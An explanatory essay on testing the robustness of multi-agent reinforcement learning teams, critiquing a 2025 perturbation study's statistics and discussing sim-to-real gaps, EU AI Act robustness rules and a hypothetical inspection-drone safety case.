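Li and colleagues call these environments real-world because they are based on real robots or data, but the experiments ran in simulators. They also left out the only traffic task modelled on a real city, Monaco.

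Twelve of the 13 perturbations affect observations or actions, and the other changes the environment. The twelve are random, greedy or learned, and each applies to one agent or to all. Li and colleagues also varied 15 hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) one at a time, for a total of 34 configurations. They evaluated each trained team 27 times: once without perturbation, 13 times for robustness and 13 times for resilience. With five random seeds, this makes 5 × 27 × 18 × 34 = 82,620 experiments, which took about 230,000 GPU-hours.

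That total is only a rough guide to the study's size. It counts evaluations rather than trained teams, and the calculation doesn't multiply by the three algorithms. The published list of settings also contains 28 changes plus the default, which makes 29 configurations rather than 34.

### Does a high nominal score predict robustness?

Li and colleagues measured this with Pearson's correlation coefficient r, which is 1 when two quantities lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Nominal performance was a good predictor of performance under mild perturbations but a worse one under severe perturbations. The loss of predictive power correlated strongly with severity, at r = 0.85 for robustness and r = 0.76 for resilience. These two figures describe how closely predictive power depends on severity, not how well nominal performance predicts robustness or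 resilience.

The pattern was less clear for action perturbations (r = 0.37, not statistically significant). The correlation rose to 0.69 after Li and colleagues removed MADDPG, but a correlation obtained by leaving out an algorithm because it doesn't fit is weak support for a general rule. For changed environments, r was 0.99 but still not significant, which is possible only with about three data points, probably one per algorithm.

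Part of the finding follows from the definition of robustness. Li and colleagues measure it as the return under perturbation, not as the share of nominal return that the policy keeps. As the perturbation shrinks to nothing, the correlation between this measure and nominal return must therefore approach 1. If one team's return falls from 100 to 80 and another's from 70 to 69, the first counts as more robust even though it lost far more. Nominal performance can thus help a developer choose the team that will score highest under slight noise, but not the team that the noise affects least.

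### Weaker correlation is not zero correlation

To test whether teams that did well under one perturbation also did well under another, Li and colleagues calculated the correlation for every pair of perturbations. Correlations were lower between different kinds of perturbation (observation, action and environment) than within a kind, and they also differed between perturbing one agent and perturbing all. Li and colleagues call these groups "uncorrelated" in their section headings and write in the abstract that robustness does not generalize across them.

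Their statistics support a weaker claim. They used analysis of variance (ANOVA), which tests whether groups have different averages. If correlations averaged 0.9 within a kind and 0.6 between kinds, an ANOVA could easily show a significant difference, even though 0.6 is still a substantial correlation.

The analysis also seems to count every pair twice. Thirteen perturbations form 78 pairs, but the reported degrees of freedom imply 156 values, which is 13 × 12. Correcting for this would roughly halve the test statistic F.

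| Comparison | Reported F | F with each pair counted once | F needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of perturbation, robustness | 9.53 | about 4.7 | 3.1 |
| Kinds of perturbation, resilience | 14.51 | about 7.1 | 3.1 |
| One agent or all, robustness | 4.36 | about 2.1 | 4.0 |
| One agent or all, resilience | 7.00 | about 3.5 | 4.0 |

The difference between kinds of perturbation remains significant after the correction, but the difference between perturbing one agent and perturbing all agents does not. Even the corrected values overstate the significance, because each perturbation appears in 12 pairs and the pairs are not independent.

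Another problem with comparing perturbations of one agent to perturbations of all agents is that they may differ in strength as well as scope. According to the main text, a disturbing policy chooses a single victim's actions one time in five, but according to the appendix, the learned adversary controls its victim completely.

All of these correlations partly reflect nominal performance, because a team that has learned its task well tends to score higher under every mild perturbation. Repeating the analysis with the fraction of nominal performance each team retains, instead of its raw score, would show how much of the correlation is due to robustness.

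#### Different algorithms, different weaknesses

MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO were about equally robust overall, but MADDPG did better under action perturbations, while the other two did better under observation perturbations. Testing only one kind of perturbation would therefore have favoured either MADDPG or the other two.

Li and colleagues suggest that MADDPG is robust to disturbed actions because it adds noise to its actions throughout training, whereas MAPPO and HAPPO become more deterministic as they learn. This is plausible, and a tester could check whether MADDPG teams trained with less noise lose the advantage. Li and colleagues attribute MAPPO and HAPPO's robustness to disturbed observations to their centralised critic, which is less convincing because MADDPG has one too.

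### How much can hyperparameters do?

Hyperparameters had a stronger effect than the choice of algorithm in 9 of the 18 tasks. Li and colleagues recommend the settings below, based on paired t-tests with p < 0.001. A larger t means a clearer average difference.

| Setting | Recommendation | t |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of the critic | higher than the policy's | 10.02 |
| GAE, which uses value estimates to smooth the estimated benefit of each action | off | 7.44 |
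| One shared network for all agents | off, unless the agents are alike | 7.01 |
| Exploration in MAPPO and HAPPO | more | 6.64 |
| Leaky ReLU, an activation function that also responds to negative inputs | use instead of ReLU | 6.31 |
| Early stopping, which keeps the best saved version of a policy | on | 6.16 |
| PopArt, which rescales the critic's targets | off | 4.84 |

Each test has either 162 or 108 pairs, which matches 18 tasks × 3 scores × 3 algorithms, or 18 × 3 × 2 for settings that only MAPPO and HAPPO have. The scores are nominal performance, robustness and resilience, so a significant result doesn't show that a setting improves robustness in particular. Parameter sharing has 162 pairs even though HAPPO doesn't support it, and the paper doesn't explain why.

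Some of the advice depends on the task. In tests without perturbations, turning off GAE cut a MAPPO team's reward on a six-joint HalfCheetah robot from 19,273 to 6,629. Giving each agent its own network raised that team's reward to 28,280 but lowered a three-Marine StarCraft team's reward from 18.6 to 11.6. In Li and colleagues' analysis of how settings work in combination, Leaky ReLU and turning off GAE had negative weights, while a higher critic learning rate still had a positive weight.

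#### What the 34.78% means

Choosing the best settings for each task raised nominal performance by 52.60% on average, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34%. These percentages come from

(R_new − R_default) / (R_default − R_untrained),

so they compare the gain from tuning with the gain from default training. If an untrained team earned 20 under perturbation and the default team 70, a 34.78% improvement would bring the return to about 87. The formula produces huge percentages when default training barely helps. This may be why changing one hyperparameter could alter robustness by as much as 1,123%, and it is a reason to limit extreme values before averaging, as Li and colleagues did.

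The larger problem is that they chose the settings using the same scores they reported, so luck can inflate the gains, as it inflates MADRID's regret estimates. If 20 configurations were equally robust and the measurement noise had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the highest-scoring one would look about 19 points better than average.

Li and colleagues also applied the chosen settings to ERNIE, a robust training method, and its robustness rose by 65.83%. This partly addresses the objection, because it required new training runs, so lucky scores in the original runs can't explain the whole gain. But the tasks and perturbations were the same, so the settings may still be specialised to them.

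Early stopping raises the same issue more directly. At regular intervals during training, Li and colleagues measured nominal performance, robustness and resilience, and saved the version with the highest total. On those measurements, the saved version can't have a lower total than the final one, so comparing them was bound to favour early stopping. Combined with the other settings, early stopping raised robustness by 13.62% and nominal performance by 2.85%. A fair test would choose the version using some perturbations and score it on held-out ones, which play no part in training, tuning or selection.

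The study covers only algorithms that train a policy network directly, because many of its tasks need continuous actions. It therefore excludes VDN and QMIX, the algorithms tested in much of the research on attacks in StarCraft.

### Robust training judged on unseen perturbations

Studies of robust training provide more direct evidence of how a team trained to withstand one perturbation performs under another. Correlations among ordinary teams don't show this.

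#### From small changes to a free adversary

M3DDPG, a variant of MADDPG, trains each agent as if the others' actions always shifted slightly in the most harmful direction. It finds the shift with one gradient step:

ε̂ⱼ = −α ∇Q with respect to aⱼ,

where aⱼ is another agent's action and α sets the size of the step. Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, tested it in four games with one opponent each. They froze the trained agents and trained a new opponent from scratch to minimise their reward. The M3DDPG agents earned more than MADDPG agents in all four games, so training against small shifts gave some protection against an opponent free to do anything. The researchers also warn that one gradient step finds only locally worst actions, and that M3DDPG agents may still do badly against very different opponents.

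The 2025 study cites M3DDPG as an example of robustness to small changes in every agent that doesn't carry over to a large change in one. M3DDPG can improve on MADDPG and still be easy to defeat.

#### From actions to observations

EIR-MAPPO trains a team to cope with a hostile member. In half of the training episodes, an adversary takes over one agent, and the others learn to estimate from its behaviour which agent has been taken over. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, tested the method in a small matrix game, a foraging task and a StarCraft battle. They froze the policies and trained new adversaries against each agent in turn. They also tested the policies with random teammates, adversaries trained on other teams, and errors of up to 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0 in one agent's observations.

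EIR-MAPPO remained robust to observation errors even though it was not trained on them. RMAAC, which trains against observation errors, withstood them but failed against disturbed actions. EIR-MAPPO outperformed the other methods by about 6% in the first two environments and 25% in StarCraft, averaged over all the perturbations.

The 2025 study cites this work as showing that policies trained against disturbed actions remain vulnerable to observation errors. The original paper reports the opposite, even though the two papers share a first author. Its results are evidence that robustness transfers from actions to observations, but not from observations to actions.

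There is a good reason for this asymmetry. An observation error can harm the team only by making the victim act differently. An adversary that fully controls the victim's actions, and has the same information as the observation attacker, could make it act in exactly that way. For any agent i,

worst return with i's actions controlled ≤ worst return with i's observations changed.

A team that can withstand any behaviour by robot 3 can also withstand whatever robot 3 does because of an error in its camera. The reverse is not true, because small camera errors may never cause robot 3 to take the most harmful action.

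The argument holds only if the adversary controls every action of the same agents. An adversary that chooses one action in five may do less damage than an observation attack that misleads the victim at every step. A test that controls one agent also doesn't measure robustness to errors that affect all of them. For these reasons, the argument doesn't apply to many of the pairs in the 2025 study, so the study's lower correlations don't contradict the EIR-MAPPO result.

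Testers can also use this inequality to check their attacks. If a team scores lower when one agent has false observations than when an adversary fully controls that agent, the adversary was too weak and needs more training.

#### From observations to the environment

Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, introduced ERNIE, which trains policies to respond smoothly to small changes in their observations. For each observation o, it finds the error δ within the budget that changes the policy's output most, then adds a penalty for the size of that change:

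max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D(π(o + δ), π(o)),

where D measures the difference between two outputs.

If the action probabilities change by at most L times the size of the observation error, ε, the expected return provably changes by at most 2Lε / (1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. This bound is loose over long episodes. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it is 2,000L, but with rewards between −1 and 1, returns can never differ by more than 200, so the bound is informative only when L is below 0.1. It also covers only observation errors, so any protection against changed environments has to be shown by experiment.

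In their main experiments, Bukharin and colleagues trained agents to control four traffic signals on a small road grid under normal conditions, then tested them with different car speeds, traffic flows and road layouts, and with observation noise. ERNIE was more stable than the ordinary algorithm under each change. A control that replaced the worst-case perturbation δ with Gaussian noise did well on Gaussian noise but poorly when car speeds changed, so testing only Gaussian noise would have made it look robust.

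M3DDPG gave some protection against observation noise in separate tests on simple particle worlds, although its training perturbs only actions. This again fits the asymmetry between actions and observations. Bukharin and colleagues handled disturbed actions in the traffic task with a second version of ERNIE designed for that purpose, so that result doesn't show transfer.

#### Results from 2025 and 2026

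WALL, a defence that Lee and colleagues trained against their Wolfpack attack, beat other robust methods in tests on VDN teams, both without an attack and under several kinds of attack. But a defence can do well on all the attacks in one study and still fail against a new one. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports that earlier robust methods held up well against the attacks they were designed for, but their performance dropped sharply under the paper's new attack. IBAL, which was trained against that attack, also withstood other attacks on observations and actions. Its training already perturbs observations and actions, so its lead over other methods in games with a disabled unit is better evidence of transfer.

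*Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) covers the value-based methods that the 2025 study left out. It trains teams for the worst case in an uncertainty set of size ρ. On a StarCraft map where three Stalkers face five Zealots, a small ρ clearly improved performance outside the training conditions, but a large ρ made the teams too cautious and reduced that performance. A method tested at only one value of ρ could therefore appear helpful or harmful depending on the value chosen.

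*ASGARD* (2026) studies attacks on the control signals of individual drones rather than teams. It trained a defence on attacks on pitch, then tested it on attacks on roll, thrust and gain. Drones with this defence completed 77% of missions and crashed in 7%, compared with 49% and 35% for an earlier defence trained the same way. All four attacks are action perturbations, so the result shows transfer within one kind of perturbation.

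### What a minimal test suite must contain

If robustness carries over better within a kind of perturbation than between kinds, a test suite needs observation, action and environment perturbations. The 2025 study gives weaker evidence that scope, the number of agents perturbed, also matters, but Zhou and Liu's attacks showed that results can change sharply when the number of victims rises from one to two. A cautious suite therefore includes tests that perturb one agent and tests that perturb all agents. For each combination of kind and scope, the table gives one perturbation that developers may use freely and one that they hold out.

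| Kind | Agents affected | Available during development | Held out for the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | one | Gaussian noise | an attack learned against the final policy |
| Observation | all | Gaussian noise | an attack learned against the final policy |
| Action | one | random actions | a newly trained hostile teammate |
| Action | all | occasional random actions | occasional actions from a learned adversary |
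| Environment | all | random values of some parameters | the worst values found for other parameters |

This makes ten perturbations. Adding one nominal test and a resilience test after each perturbation brings the total to 21 evaluations, compared with 27 in the 2025 study. Teams that exchange messages or work with unfamiliar partners need more rows, since that study tested neither.

At least one budget for each perturbation should be large enough to cause a clear loss. Mild perturbations mostly leave teams in the same order as no perturbation, although a developer may still need them to check whether a team meets an absolute requirement.

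The tester should report every row separately. If a study averaged results across the 13 perturbations of Li and colleagues with equal weight, the one environment perturbation would make up only a thirteenth of the score, and a team that failed whenever the environment changed could still look robust.

Holding out one attack of each kind tests whether a policy has become specialised to particular attacks, but not how it would cope with an unexpected kind of perturbation. To estimate that, developers can train three teams by the same method, leaving a different kind out of each team's training and tuning, and then test each team on the omitted kind. If they don't know what the next perturbation will be, the weakest of the three results is the most relevant.

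## What does a passed test allow one to claim about deployment?

Zhou and Liu call robustness testing "an essential step for confirming the trustworthiness" of a trained model, but it may not be sufficient. A failed test can be enough to reject a team of agents, because nobody should rely on a team that breaks down under a fault it will certainly meet. A passed test shows only that the score stayed above a threshold in a simulator, over a certain number of episodes and under certain perturbations. That can't settle a claim about real-world deployment, such as that a team of drones will hit something in fewer than one mission in 1,000.

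A deployed system that also contains hand-built guards, as the one on Interstate 24 does, may be acceptable even if its policies would fail some tests on their own.

The step from the score to the claim rests on four premises.

| Premise | Example of how it fails | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The perturbation set covers what will occur | signals respond late, but the test disturbed only the sensors | fault logs, maintenance records, trial operation |
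| The simulator is faithful | real drones fly slower than simulated ones | the same manoeuvres measured in both |
| The failure criterion captures the harm | the return stays high while drones collide | separate records of harmful events |
| The team and its surroundings stay as tested | a motor wears out, or a neighbour's robots get new software | monitoring after deployment |

Once a test is reasonably large, these premises limit the claim more than the number of episodes does. Let p be the failure rate under tested conditions and q the share of missions that meet untested ones. Since every mission in untested conditions might fail, the developer can claim only that

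P(failure) ≤ (1 − q)p + q.

Suppose 3,000 episodes without a failure have shown that p, the failure rate under the tested conditions, is below 0.1%, but 2% of missions encounter conditions the test did not cover. All of those missions could fail, so the bound on the overall failure rate is 2.1%. Another million episodes without a failure would lower it only to 2.0%. Both bounds assume that p is the same in deployment as in the simulator.

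### What the perturbation set leaves out

Zhou and Liu acknowledge that perturbations are too diverse for any test to cover them all, and conclude that testers should use the most damaging attacks. Testing with those attacks doesn't help with perturbations that were not tested, because robustness to one kind does not reliably carry over to another.

In *Sim2Signal*, for example, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) trained traffic signal controllers in one simulator and ran them in a second one that stood in for the real world. They used ten road networks with 1 to 16 signals, based on five real locations. After matching the two simulators, they changed what the detectors reported, how the signals carried out commands, how vehicles moved, or the city's goals. The unmodified policies did worse under all four kinds of change.

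Delay caused the largest losses in travel time. The controllers chose a signal phase every 10 seconds, but the signals took 20 to 60 seconds to respond. Li and colleagues' large study of cooperative teams did not include delay among its 13 perturbations, so a team could withstand all 13 and still fail on hardware that responds late.

Developers also cannot easily guess which omissions matter. Real signal controllers forbid many phase changes that simulators allow. In three of their settings, Al Rafi and colleagues imposed American rules that ruled out about 43% of these changes, yet restrictions of this type were among the least harmful modifications in the study. Developers therefore need evidence from outside the test, such as fault logs and trial operation, to decide what to include in it.

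### Measured gaps between simulation and reality

Both sides of the traffic experiment are simulators, so it measures the effect of known differences but can't reveal unknown ones. Field measurements can reveal unknown differences, but they are scarcer and usually much smaller.

Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained racing drones in simulation and flew them in an indoor hall without retraining. They compared a policy trained alone, which earned reward for progress towards the next gate, with one trained against an opponent, which earned most for getting ahead. On a figure-eight track, average speed differed between simulation and reality by 0.76 m/s for the first policy and 0.43 m/s for the second. Neither policy crashed in the simulated flights in this comparison, but some real flights ended in crashes.

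Both policies came from the same simulator, with the same randomisation, and flew on the same hardware. The size of the gap therefore depends on the policy as well as the simulator, perhaps because one policy relies on an inaccuracy that hardly affects the other. A developer can't measure the gap once and assume it will be the same for every policy trained in that simulator.

The races also showed how one agent's simulation error can become a perturbation for the others, a problem that arises only with several agents. In simulation, the competitively trained policy won 66% of its races against an opponent trained with an extra reward for overtaking. Its three real races against the same opponent all ended in draws after crashes. The opponent had transferred badly to real hardware, and its unusual flying led the competitively trained policy to crash, twice when that policy had a clear lead.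 If the win rate were still 66%, the chance of winning none of three races would be only about 4%, so the result is suggestive, but it rests on very few races.

Even this trial was easier than outdoor use. A system of 25 cameras gave each drone its own position and its opponent's more than 100 times a second, so the races did not test onboard sensing.

Sensors can behave differently in deployment than in simulation. *LEARN* (2025) describes a navigation policy for teams of 47-gram drones with small distance sensors. These sensors detect other drones in reality but not in the training simulator, so the deployed software replaces the reading with the 2-metre maximum whenever another drone is in view. A test in the original simulator can't show whether this correction works.

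Some policies transfer well from simulation to real drones. In *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs* (2026), five drones that exchanged no messages flew through indoor obstacles and a small forest without colliding. Flight trials are usually too few to show that collisions are rare, but successful ones can rule out a gross mismatch between the simulator and reality.

A low score on real hardware can also mean that the task is harder there for any policy. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) checks for this by running two policies on the same physical system, one trained in simulation and one trained on the system itself, and finds a severe gap between them. The result is not specific to teams, but the same comparison would work for them.

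There is less evidence for other uses. Beerwerth and colleagues moved a connected-vehicle policy from simulation to a physical testbed, where it performed worse. Li and colleagues ran their power-grid tests only in a simulator, so those tests can't measure how much performance would be lost outside it.

Without a field trial, a developer can at least list what the simulator assumes. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) does this for an intersection in Kuwait. The traffic volumes come from road sensors, but several other parameters are simulator defaults that nobody checked against local measurements. Every simulated driver obeys the signals, so readers can tell that the study provides no evidence about red-light running.

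### When the score and the harm differ

Even in a faithful simulator, a test can measure the wrong outcome. In the *LEARN* simulations, the share of drones that crossed an obstacle field and reached their goals without a collision fell from 97.5% in teams of eight to 88.2% in teams of 24. The share of missions in which every drone succeeded fell much further, from 88% to 16%.

The relevant success rate depends on the harm a failure could cause. The rate per drone may be enough if a failed drone only means a missing photograph, but the developer needs the rate per mission if any collision could drop debris on people. The simulator also lets drones bounce apart after a collision and fly on, whereas real drones might fall.

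The objective can also be wrong. Al Rafi and colleagues trained controllers on a standard traffic reward, then scored them on objectives that gave weight to factors such as emissions, fairness or near-collisions. In every network and setting, these controllers did worse than one trained on the scoring objective. A robustness test based on the training reward would have missed this shortfall.

### What changes after the test

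A frozen policy's hardware and surroundings change after deployment. *Position* (2026) argues that deployed reinforcement learning policies should keep learning because hardware wears, situations arise that never occurred in simulation, and goals shift once people see the system at work.

Continual learning complicates testing because each update produces a policy that nobody has tested. A compromise is to collect data continuously but update the deployed weights only periodically, testing each new set before it replaces the old one.

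Corrections need testing too. When detectors failed in the traffic study, the controller often performed worse with even the best available correction than with none. Some methods also improved performance on one road network but reduced it on another.

### Do adversarial tests overstate or understate the danger?

Some critics object that adversarial tests assume implausible attackers. An attacker with the access to a drone team that RTCA requires could probably switch off the motors instead. Ordinary faults aren't timed for the worst moment, so they should cause fewer failures than an attack does.

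The usual reply is that an attack can reveal a weakness that much simpler events also trigger. In the drone races, the opponent that caused the crashes wasn't designed as an adversary.

The opposite objection is that these tests understate the danger because they include only perturbations that someone thought of. Testers also tend to change one thing at a time. A real storm can blind detectors, slow traffic and cut communications at once, but Al Rafi and colleagues leave simultaneous gaps of different kinds to future work.

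Both objections can apply to the same test, because an adversarial score measures what happens if a perturbation occurs, and a risk estimate also needs the probability that it occurs. Suppose an attack on a drone's camera occurs in one mission in 100,000 and causes a collision in 60% of those missions, adding 6 collisions per million missions. Suppose also that reflected satellite signals near steel structures, which nobody tested, affect one mission in 200 and cause a collision in 10% of those, adding 500 per million. The test would make the camera look like the main problem and miss a cause of about 80 times as many collisions.

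This calculation is less reliable for deliberate attacks, because a rare attack may become common if the weakness behind it becomes public and is profitable to exploit. Developers therefore have reason to fix weaknesses that a plausible attacker could exploit, even if no one has done so yet.

### What laws and standards require

The EU AI Act's main robustness rule, given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from interaction with people or "other systems". A separate paragraph of the article covers deliberate attacks.

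Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no metric, perturbation set or threshold. It requires the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that terms such as "consistent" performance and "lifecycle" also lack clear definitions. Article 13 usefully requires providers to state in the instructions the level of robustness that they tested and that users can expect.

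None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. It also changed how the Act applies to machinery. The current position for the main uses of multi-agent policies is as follows.

| Use | How the requirements apply | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signals and power grids | directly, if the policy is a safety component | 2 December 2027 |
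| Warehouse robots | through machinery rules, which must reflect the Act's requirements | by 2 August 2028 |
| Drones | through aviation rules, whose drafters must take the requirements into account | no fixed date |

Many traffic systems might not count as "safety components". According to the regulation's introductory text, the term doesn't cover AI intended only to optimise performance or make a service more efficient. A team of signal controllers sold only to shorten journeys might therefore fall outside Article 15, even though its failures could block an ambulance.

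The Act also does not specify whether a team counts as one AI system or several. If six drones form one system, a miscommunication between them is a fault within that system, but if each drone is its own system, the same event is an interaction with "other systems". Article 15 covers both cases, but the choice could affect which company is responsible when the drones have different makers. The European Union's list of technology codes, which define what each assessment body is competent to examine, includes codes for systems that learn from their environment and for agentic AI, but none for teams of learned policies.

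Four other documents often guide developers.

| Document | What it asks for | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (United States, 2023, voluntary) | testing before deployment and regularly afterwards, with a record of the limits of the results | metrics, perturbations and thresholds |
| ISO/IEC 24029 (2021 and 2023) | statistical, formal and empirical methods of assessing a neural network's robustness | which inputs and properties matter for the task |
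| ISO 21448 (2022, road vehicles) | a search for known and unknown situations in which a vehicle is dangerous although nothing has broken | the level of remaining risk to accept |
| UL 4600 (first published in 2020, autonomous vehicles) | a safety case supported by evidence | the choice of tests and pass marks |

ISO 21448 fits learned policies well because a policy can cause an accident even when its hardware and software work as designed. But none of the four standards sets out a method for testing several learned policies as a team. A developer could apply ISO/IEC 24029 to each drone's network and still not know whether six drones will block one another.

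### A safety case for inspection drones

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. It breaks a broad claim into smaller ones and links each to its evidence, so a reader can see which claims are affected if a piece of evidence is wrong.

Suppose a company wants six drones to photograph steel bridges. All six run copies of one frozen policy. The figures below are invented.

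| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | fewer than one mission in 1,000 ends with a drone hitting a person, the bridge or another drone |
| Operating conditions | six drones of one model, daylight, wind below 8 m/s, flight below 1 m/s, nobody within 30 m, no other aircraft |
| Simulated tests | 3,000 missions with faults as common as in the maintenance logs; separate tests with learned sensor attacks, a hostile drone, long gaps in messages and slow motors |
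| Flight tests | 60 missions at two bridges |
| Fallback | a conventional controller that separates the drones |
| Monitoring | distances between drones, lost messages and every use of the fallback |

The 3,000 missions support the claimed rate if none ends in a collision. The attacks show which faults the team can't survive, but they don't measure how often failures would occur. The company must fix each of these faults, set operating conditions that exclude it, or argue that it is rare enough to accept.

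Sixty flights without a collision would show only that the collision rate is below about 5%. Their main use is to check the simulator. If the real drones came up to 0.5 m closer to each other than the simulator predicted for the same routes, the company should count every simulated mission with a separation below 0.5 m as a collision. If 12 of the 3,000 missions had a separation that small, the estimated rate is 0.4%, four times the claimed limit, and the claim fails even though no drone collided in any test.

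#### Remaining doubts

This correction assumes that the simulator is at least as accurate in emergencies as in ordinary flight, and 60 ordinary flights can't confirm that. Results from two bridges may also not hold for the rest. In the traffic study, losses varied greatly between road networks and tended to be largest on congested ones.

The company also can't count the six drones as six independent safeguards. They share a policy, so a situation that makes one fail may make them all fail. Article 15 mentions technical redundancy as a way to achieve robustness, but extra copies of the same network provide little protection against a flaw in that network.

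#### Fallback

If two drones come within 1.5 m of each other, or if one receives no messages for two seconds, the conventional controller sends every drone to hover at its own reserved height. Separate heights matter because six drones returning to the landing pad by the same route could collide. The company has to test this controller from the states in which the policy would hand over control, and those states may already be dangerous.

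A milder safeguard corrects the policy's actions before they become dangerous. *LEARN* uses one during training, called a control barrier function. Let h(x) be a safety margin that is positive when the drones are far enough apart. The filter picks the action u closest to the policy's own choice that satisfies

ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0,

where ḣ is the rate at which the margin changes and α is an increasing function that is zero when its input is zero. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but must stop shrinking when it reaches zero. Sometimes no available action satisfies the condition, for instance when a drone is boxed in by its neighbours, so the team would still need the other fallback.

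The speed limit in the operating conditions also helps the drones cope with poor communication. In the *LEARN* simulations, eight drones succeeded about as often when they exchanged positions 5 times a second as when they did so 50 times a second, which the paper attributes to their flying slower than 1 m/s on average. The messages in that test were infrequent but regular, so the company still needs its own test with long gaps between messages.

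#### Monitoring

Collisions should be too rare to give an early warning, so the company has to track more frequent events. Suppose the company predicted from simulated tests that the fallback would take over in 2% of missions, but it takes over in 9 of the first 100. If the prediction were right, the chance of nine or more takeovers would be less than 0.1%. The company should ground the drones and find out which premise has failed, even though nobody has been harmed. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans for high-risk systems by 2 September 2027.

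#### Changes that require new tests

| Change | Evidence that no longer holds |
|---|---|
| New weights, even in one drone | all tests of the team |
| A different camera or motor | tests of related faults, and the comparison between simulator and flight |
| More drones | all results for whole missions |
| A new type of bridge | the assumed frequency of faults, and the comparison between simulator and flight |
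| Another operator's drones nearby | every result that assumed empty airspace |
| A new fallback threshold | tests of the fallback, and of the team with the fallback switched on |

Adding drones can hurt performance even when each one runs the same tested policy. The drop from 88% to 16% in the *LEARN* simulations came from increasing the size of the team. The company doesn't always have to repeat every test, though. If a new camera produces the same readings as the old one across the whole range of conditions, the company can keep its results from the tests of hostile drones and lost messages. But it has to measure the readings to show that they match, because a small difference in one drone's readings can change how the other five behave.
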